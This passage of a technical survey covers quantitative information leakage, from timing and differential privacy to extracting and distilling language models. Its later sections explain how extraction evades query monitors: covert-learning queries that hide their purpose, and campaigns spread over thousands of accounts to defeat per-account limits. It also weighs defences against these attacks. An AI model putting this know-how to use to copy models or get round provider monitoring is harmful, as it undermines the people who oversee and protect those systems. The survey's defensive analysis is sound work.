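The same arithmetic applies to copying a language model from its text. Llama 7B has about seven billion weights, which take up 112 billion bits at 16 bits each. Each token comes from a vocabulary of 32,000 and carries at most 15 bits. If every bit of the weights were unpredictable, recovering them exactly would require at least about 7.5 billion tokens of answers. Trained weights are partly predictable, so the real minimum is lower. This minimum also matters little for distillation, which trains another model to imitate the answers and doesn't require the original weights.

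### Attackers who learn as they go

The password attacker uses each reply to choose his next guess. Köpf and Basin (2007), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks*, represented such a strategy as a tree. Each query splits the remaining possible keys into groups, the observation reveals which group contains the real key, and the attacker chooses his next query based on that group.

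One example has four equally likely keys, numbered 1 to 4, and three possible queries:

- whether the key is 1
- whether it is 1 or 2
- whether it is 4

The attacker first asks whether the key is 1 or 2. If the answer is yes, he asks whether it is 1. If the first answer is no, he asks whether it is 4. He always finds the key in two queries. An attacker who had to choose his queries in advance would need all three, since any two leave one pair of keys that he can't tell apart.

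To be sure of identifying any password, an attacker who adapts each guess to the earlier results needs 201 guesses, while one who has to write out the whole list beforehand needs about 201 billion. Finding the last letter requires guesses in which the first seven letters are already right, so the prewritten list must include 25 guesses for every possible sequence of seven letters.

The capacity bound still holds when an attacker chooses each query based on earlier outputs. If each query has at most m possible outputs, n queries can produce at most mⁿ different output sequences, so they leak at most n × log₂ m bits.

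Köpf and Basin then calculated how much uncertainty remains after n queries by the best possible attacker. In the four-key example, it falls from 2 bits to 1 and then to 0. A later version of the work also presents the result as a function of the number of interactions, which helps designers who can limit how often someone may query a system or use a key. Köpf and Basin also measured the remaining uncertainty as the average number of guesses needed to find the key, which in this example falls from 2.5 to 1.5 to 1. The theory also works with other measures. *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* compares adaptive and non-adaptive attackers using any measure of uncertainty that meets two mild mathematical conditions.

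### Differential privacy in bits

A differentially private database is also a channel, with the records as the secret and the noisy answer as the observation. Each row of the channel matrix gives the probabilities of the possible answers for one set of records. Noninterference is the case where ε is 0 and every row is the same. When ε is larger, it limits how much two rows can differ if their sets of records differ in one person's data.

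Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, used this description to turn ε into a limit on min-entropy leakage. They supposed that the attacker already knows everyone else's data. What he learns about the remaining person is then at most

log₂ e^ε ≈ 1.44ε bits

This holds whatever he believed beforehand. In *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, a companion paper, Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011) gave a tighter limit for a person whose data could have any of v equally likely values:

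log₂ (v × e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε))

Absence from the database counts as one of the values. If the attacker wants to know only whether someone is in the database, v is 2 and the secret holds one bit. An ε of 1 then allows at most 0.55 bits to leak. This is the same guarantee as before in different units, because a suspicion that rises from 50 to 73.1 per cent grows by a factor of 1.46, and log₂ 1.46 is 0.55. An ε of 0.1 allows 0.07 bits, while an ε of 10 allows more than 0.999 bits.

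The limit for the whole database is the limit for one person multiplied by the number of people. With 10,000 people and an ε of 1, about 5,500 of the 10,000 bits could leak. The database is meant to reveal facts about the group, so this is not a flaw. A particular query may leak far less. If the system publishes a single count between 0 and 10,000, the capacity bound limits leakage to 13.3 bits, however the system adds the noise.

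Low leakage in bits doesn't guarantee differential privacy. A system might publish nothing 999,999 times in a million and otherwise reveal whether a particular patient has a disease. If both answers are equally likely, the min-entropy leakage is about 1.4 millionths of a bit. But the output "has the disease" is possible for one database and impossible for its neighbour, so no value of ε satisfies the definition of differential privacy. Alvim and colleagues explained that min-entropy leakage averages over all observations, so a very rare one hardly affects it. Differential privacy limits every observation separately, however rare.

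### Computing costs, priors and missing channels

These measures generally ignore how much computation an attack requires. Köpf and Basin assumed an attacker with unlimited computing power, who could work out any RSA private key from the public key because the public modulus has only one pair of prime factors. His uncertainty would be zero before he timed anything, so the timings could leak nothing. To get a meaningful figure for Kocher's attack, the analyst has to leave the public key out of the calculation and treat the secret exponent as random.

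The opposite problem arises when the observations contain the secret but nobody can extract it in a reasonable time. Dinur and Nissim's first reconstruction attack, which queries every possible subset, is an example. François-Xavier Standaert, Tal Malkin and Moti Yung therefore proposed evaluating chips with both an information-theoretic measure of how much the chip leaks and a security measure of how well a particular attacker can use the leakage.

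Most of the calculations also require a prior, the probability the attacker assigns to each possible secret before observing any output. All values of a properly generated key are equally likely, but nobody knows the right probabilities for a private conversation or the weights of a language model. The capacity bound holds for every prior, so it can be used without choosing one, but it often greatly overestimates the leakage.

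The attacker's prior may also be wrong. *Belief in Information Flow*, by Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, argues that measures based on uncertainty are inadequate in that case. Suppose an attacker is 90 per cent sure that a password is "sunshine" and gives "football" and "princess" 5 per cent each. The password is really "princess". He tries "sunshine", and the program rejects it. His uncertainty has risen from 0.57 bits to 1 bit, so the leakage by Shannon's measure is negative. But the probability he gives to the real password has risen from 5 to 50 per cent. The paper proposes measuring the accuracy of the attacker's beliefs instead of his certainty.

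All the measures also depend on a complete list of what the attacker can see. Sabelfeld and Myers pointed out that a program might be secure on an abstract computer that uses no power and insecure on a real smart card. Hertzbleed later exposed the same kind of gap in constant-time code. When the analyst adds an overlooked by-product to the channel table as new columns, the calculated leakage either stays the same or increases. A query system with an ε of 0.1 leaks at most 0.07 bits about whether one person is in the database if the attacker sees only its answers, but an attacker who can also time a program he wrote may learn the whole bit.

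## Where the cases differ, and which defences carry over

The eight attacks fit one description, but a defence that stops one may be useless against another. The table compares the attacks on five points that affect the choice of defence.

| Case | By-product or answer | Removable without losing the function | Secret | Can the attacker check his result? | Is part of the secret useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
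| Response times | By-product | Yes | Short key | Yes | Only if he can work out the rest |
| Power use | By-product | Mostly | Short key, or a network's weights | Yes | Key: as above. Weights: yes |
| Processor caches | By-product | Yes | Short key, or text | Key: yes. Text: rarely | Key: as above. Text: yes |
| Prompt caches | Mostly by-product | Yes | Another user's prompt | Yes, a match confirms a guess | Yes |
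| Encrypted traffic | By-product | Yes | Subject or text | Rarely | Yes |
| Statistical queries | Answer | No | People's records | Partly, against other answers | Yes |
| Token scores | Answer | Scores: yes. Text: no | One layer, or a prompt | Layer: yes, by predicting new scores | Layer: hardly. Prompt: yes |
| Written answers | Answer | No | Abilities, reasoning or training text | Abilities: yes, by testing the copy | Yes |

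Token scores are an in-between case. They are part of the answer, but many customers need only the text, so a provider can withhold the scores and still offer its main product.

The larger the secret, the faster a leak must be to matter. At 0.1 bits per second, a 128-bit key leaks in about 21 minutes, while the weights of Llama 7B would take about 35,000 years. At Meltdown's top speed, the weights would leak in less than eight hours, so their size protects them only against slow channels. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) found that side-channel attacks on models had mostly recovered the architecture (the arrangement of the layers), which takes far fewer bits to describe than the weights.

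An attacker who can check his result doesn't need the side channel to reveal all of it. In the power attack on DES, for example, he could test every possible value of the key bits that the traces didn't reveal. Someone who reconstructs a conversation from packet lengths can't check his guesses this way, so his mistakes stay in the text.

Unlike an incomplete key, a half-trained student model is already useful. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, trained a small language model on mathematical questions with answers from a published dataset. Its score on a school mathematics test started at 3.5 per cent and rose by 7.5 points after 1,000 questions, 10.4 after 3,000 and 15.9 after 10,000. A defence that withholds nine-tenths of the observations may protect a key, but in this experiment it would still have allowed almost half the improvement.

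### Is model extraction a side-channel attack?

Many researchers would not call stealing a model by querying it a side-channel attack. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) defines side-channel attacks on models as exploiting unintended leakage from the physical implementation "rather than directly querying the model interface". *TrEEStealer* (2026), which describes an attack that steals decision trees through leaks from an enclave (a protected area of a processor), also treats attacks through an API as a separate category.

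The argument for this narrow definition is that a model answering a question is doing what its owner sells it to do. Kocher's timing leak came from the way programmers had written RSA, and a different program could compute the same function without the leak. But any program that returns the same logits as gpt-3.5-turbo reveals the same width. Delimited release also supports this view, because the company chose to release the answers and therefore released whatever follows from them.

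Supporters of a wider definition can reply that permission to ask questions does not include permission to rebuild the model. Likewise, a researcher who may ask for salary totals has no permission to work out Dodd's salary, though neither breaks the access rule. The mathematics is also much the same. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats extraction as active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Köpf and Basin's side-channel attacker chooses his queries in the same way.

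Some researchers already use the term "side channel" for leaks through intended outputs. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) applies it to a detector that tells people whether a language model wrote a text. If the detector compares the text with a log of the model's past outputs, a correct "yes" reveals that the model gave similar text to another user.

Prompt-cache and packet-length leaks meet even the narrow definition, because a provider could give the same answers with separate caches and packets of equal length. Token scores and distillation meet only the wide one. Distillation fits even that one poorly, because the student model learns abilities that the provider displays in every answer, and it is hard to name a secret those answers were supposed to withhold. The people behind the reported distillation campaigns also broke rules about who may have an account,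 although any customer could have asked the same questions.

The narrow definition is more useful to engineers, because it picks out the leaks they can close without changing the answers, while the wide one is more useful to people who set access rules and need to know what those rules leave unprotected.

### What faithful answers reveal

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that people can run it but not understand it. Under a strict definition, someone who holds the rewritten program can compute nothing more than someone who can only send it inputs and read the outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, a revision of a 2001 paper) that no method achieves this for every program.

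Their proof relies on programs that nobody can learn by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. They pointed out that a program that can be learned exactly in this way is trivial to obfuscate. Someone could write a working copy from the outputs alone, so an obfuscated version would reveal nothing new.

A provider that answers faithfully therefore can't hide a function that customers can learn efficiently from its answers, even if it keeps the code on a locked server. For example, copying the lender's program took three questions.

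Other functions can stay hidden. One of the functions that Barak and colleagues use returns a secret string if the input equals a second secret string, and returns zeros otherwise. If the second string has 128 random bits, someone querying the function will almost certainly see only zeros. A password check that leaks no timing information is secure for the same reason.

Large language models fall between these examples. Nobody has published an efficient way to recover all of a large model's weights from its answers. But student models trained on those answers learn some of its abilities, so a provider that sells access to those abilities can't expect to hide them.

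*OML* (2024), which proposes a way for owners to distribute models openly and still control their use, puts a limit on how many answers an owner can safely give. To prevent an attacker from making a copy with an error of ε or less, the owner must keep the number of answers N below

N < c × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures the model's complexity, δ is the accepted chance of failure and c is a constant. If a copy must have half the error to be a threat, the owner can give about four times as many answers. An owner who doesn't know c and d can't calculate the limit from the formula. The limit applies to the total number of answers the attacker gets across all his accounts.

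### Queries that a monitor can't interpret

A provider could answer faithfully but cut off customers whose queries suggest that they are copying the model. Canetti and Karchmer (2021) showed in *Covert Learning* that this approach has a limit, because a learner can sometimes hide what they are learning from an observer who sees every query and reply.

The method relies on a problem called learning parity with noise, in which the goal is to find a secret string of bits from a set of clues. Each clue consists of a random string and a statement of whether the number of places where both strings have a 1 is odd or even. Some of these statements are false. If all were true, solving linear equations would reveal the secret, but cryptographers believe that no efficient method can find it when some are false.

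The learner uses this kind of noise to disguise his queries as random strings. Because he knows the secret used to disguise them, he can combine the replies to recover the information he wanted. An observer with limited computing power learns no more than from random examples.

In 2023, Karchmer used this result to study defences that look for extraction in the pattern of a customer's queries. A good defence of this kind should let honest customers use the model freely and stop anyone who is copying it. He proved that no efficient defence can do both for models equivalent to a decision tree of moderate size. The proof depends on several assumptions:

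- The defence judges customers only by their queries. A provider that also checks payment details or network addresses has information the theorem doesn't cover.
- The defence runs in polynomial time.
- The decision tree's size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs.
- Learning parity with noise is hard even for someone with considerably more than polynomial time.

The disguise matters only if random examples are not enough to learn the model, because otherwise an attacker could send random queries. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) reports that nobody knows whether random examples are enough to learn such trees efficiently.

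The theorem doesn't show that monitoring must fail for chatbots. A random string of bits can be a normal input to a decision tree, such as a list of a molecule's features, but a random string of tokens is gibberish that a monitor could easily notice.

### Six kinds of defence

The table shows where each kind of defence works, where it fails and who bears the cost.

| Defence | Works for | Fails for | Who pays |
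|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the dependence | By-products, through constant-time code or equal packets | Answers that must depend on the secret, and by-products the designer overlooked | Programmers, and users who get slower software or more traffic |
| Coarsen the output | Details that recipients don't need | Attackers who can combine many coarse answers | Users who needed the detail |
| Add noise | Statistics about large groups, with a privacy budget | Attackers who can average without limit | Users who need accurate answers, especially about small groups |
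| Split the secret | Chips whose shares leak separately and with enough noise | Attacks that use the answer | Chip makers, who need larger circuits |
| Isolate users | Shared caches and processors | Eavesdroppers, owners of the device, and customers questioning the same model | Operators, who lose the savings from sharing |
| Limit or detect queries | Secrets with a limit of their own, such as a key that changes after two uses | Eavesdroppers, attacks that need few observations, and attackers with many accounts | Honest customers who send many queries |

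Making the by-product independent of the secret is the only one of these defences that stays effective however many measurements the attacker makes. It works for every kind of by-product, but the designer has to deal with each one separately. For example, constant-time code doesn't hide power use, and making packets the same size doesn't hide when they were sent.

Adding noise protects individual records better than it protects models. A little noise in a count hides one person's record, but a model's weights determine the whole answer, so noise strong enough to hide them would generally ruin the answer too. Weaker noise only delays the attacker. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* proves that having a classifier deliberately return the wrong category some of the time increases the number of queries an attacker needs by only a logarithmic factor, while an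 honest customer who asks once may get a wrong answer.

Splitting the secret carries over least well, because the system has to recombine the shares to produce its answer. A masked bank card returns the same encrypted message as an unmasked one. Similarly, a company could divide a model's weights among several computers so that no single operator can steal them all, but customers could still train another model on its answers.

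Isolation protects one customer from another, so it suits prompt caches. It doesn't protect the model, because every customer's answers come from the same weights. It also requires the operator to know who the customers are, which is why separate caches failed at the gateway that Fahey tested.

### Why many accounts defeat per-user limits

A bank card can lock itself after three wrong PINs because it counts every attempt, whoever makes it. A privacy budget likewise covers every query to a database. Both limits apply to the secret rather than to each user, so attackers get no extra attempts or queries by working together.

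A language-model provider can't set a low limit on the total number of answers and stay in business, so it limits each account. An attacker with K accounts, each allowed L queries, can send K × L queries and combine the answers. In estimates from *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017), one user had extracted 28 per cent of a model after 1,000 queries. Three colluding users who sent 1,000 queries each had extracted 51 per cent, and five had extracted 69 per cent.

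The reported campaigns are much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

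A limit on requests per account could at least have slowed that campaign. It would have done little against the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, which relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. The requests came through 5,380 accounts, so each account sent fewer than six a day on average. Both descriptions come from Anthropic.

Detectors that judge one account at a time have the same weakness. In a simulation described in *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), a distilling account sends about 132 requests a day and an honest heavy user sends about 125. With these numbers, which the researchers chose, a limit low enough to stop the distilling account would also stop the honest user. *D-ADD* (2025) acknowledges that an attacker could evade its per-account defence by spreading queries over thousands of accounts. The campaigns Anthropic describes already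 used thousands of accounts.

A provider can instead examine all accounts together. Khilar tested this on real chatbot conversations, adding 50 colluding accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week. When the colluders used questions from a single mathematics dataset, detectors that judged accounts separately found them in at most 1 per cent of weeks. Detectors that looked for groups of accounts asking about similar things found them in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent.

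These results are less encouraging for a large provider. Colluders made up 14 to 50 per cent of the accounts in each test, but 50 colluders among a provider's 100,000 accounts would be only 0.05 per cent. Khilar found no usable detector once the share fell to 2.5 per cent or below. The detectors also mistook honest testing for distillation. When ten accounts worked through a standard set of mathematics questions, as a customer comparing models might, the detectors flagged them in 87 to 100 per cent of weeks.

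Campaigns that evaded every detector gave a small student model at most 42 per cent of the improvement it got from an easily detected campaign. But that figure comes from one student model and one test, and it doesn't cover companies that relay their customers' requests, which have an unlimited supply of natural questions.

If a group of honest users sometimes behaves exactly like the campaign, no test based on queries can tell them apart. Suppose such a group appears in a fraction π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a fraction α of weeks. Khilar shows that the provider can then detect the campaign in at most a fraction α/π of weeks. If α is 1 per cent and π is 20 per cent, this limit is 5 per cent. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda et al. describe a related trade-off for defences that keep a history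 of queries, although they studied attempts to fool a classifier, not copy it.

Examining accounts together can also create a new side channel. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* warns that if a detector compares each query with a log of all customers' queries, its reaction to one customer may reveal what another has asked.

Another approach is to make accounts harder to get. *ADAGE* (2025) suggests having a trusted third party check that each person has only one account, or requiring users to solve a computational puzzle. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it says distillers most often exploited. All these measures also burden honest applicants.

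*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make extra accounts less useful. In this system, the random numbers that a language model uses to pick its tokens depend on the subject of the question and on how many times the customer's account has asked about it. A customer with one account gets fresh random numbers each time, so the answers stay as varied as before. But two accounts asking similar questions for the first time get the same random numbers, so the second answer adds little to the first.

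In the simplest version, which ignores differences between questions, a student learns no more from K accounts that each send T queries than from one account that sends T queries. The usual bound on the student's error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times as large. Diao and colleagues report that students trained on such answers did worse at mathematics, programming and generating images. The protection should be weaker against a distiller whose accounts send questions on different subjects, because only similar questions share random numbers.
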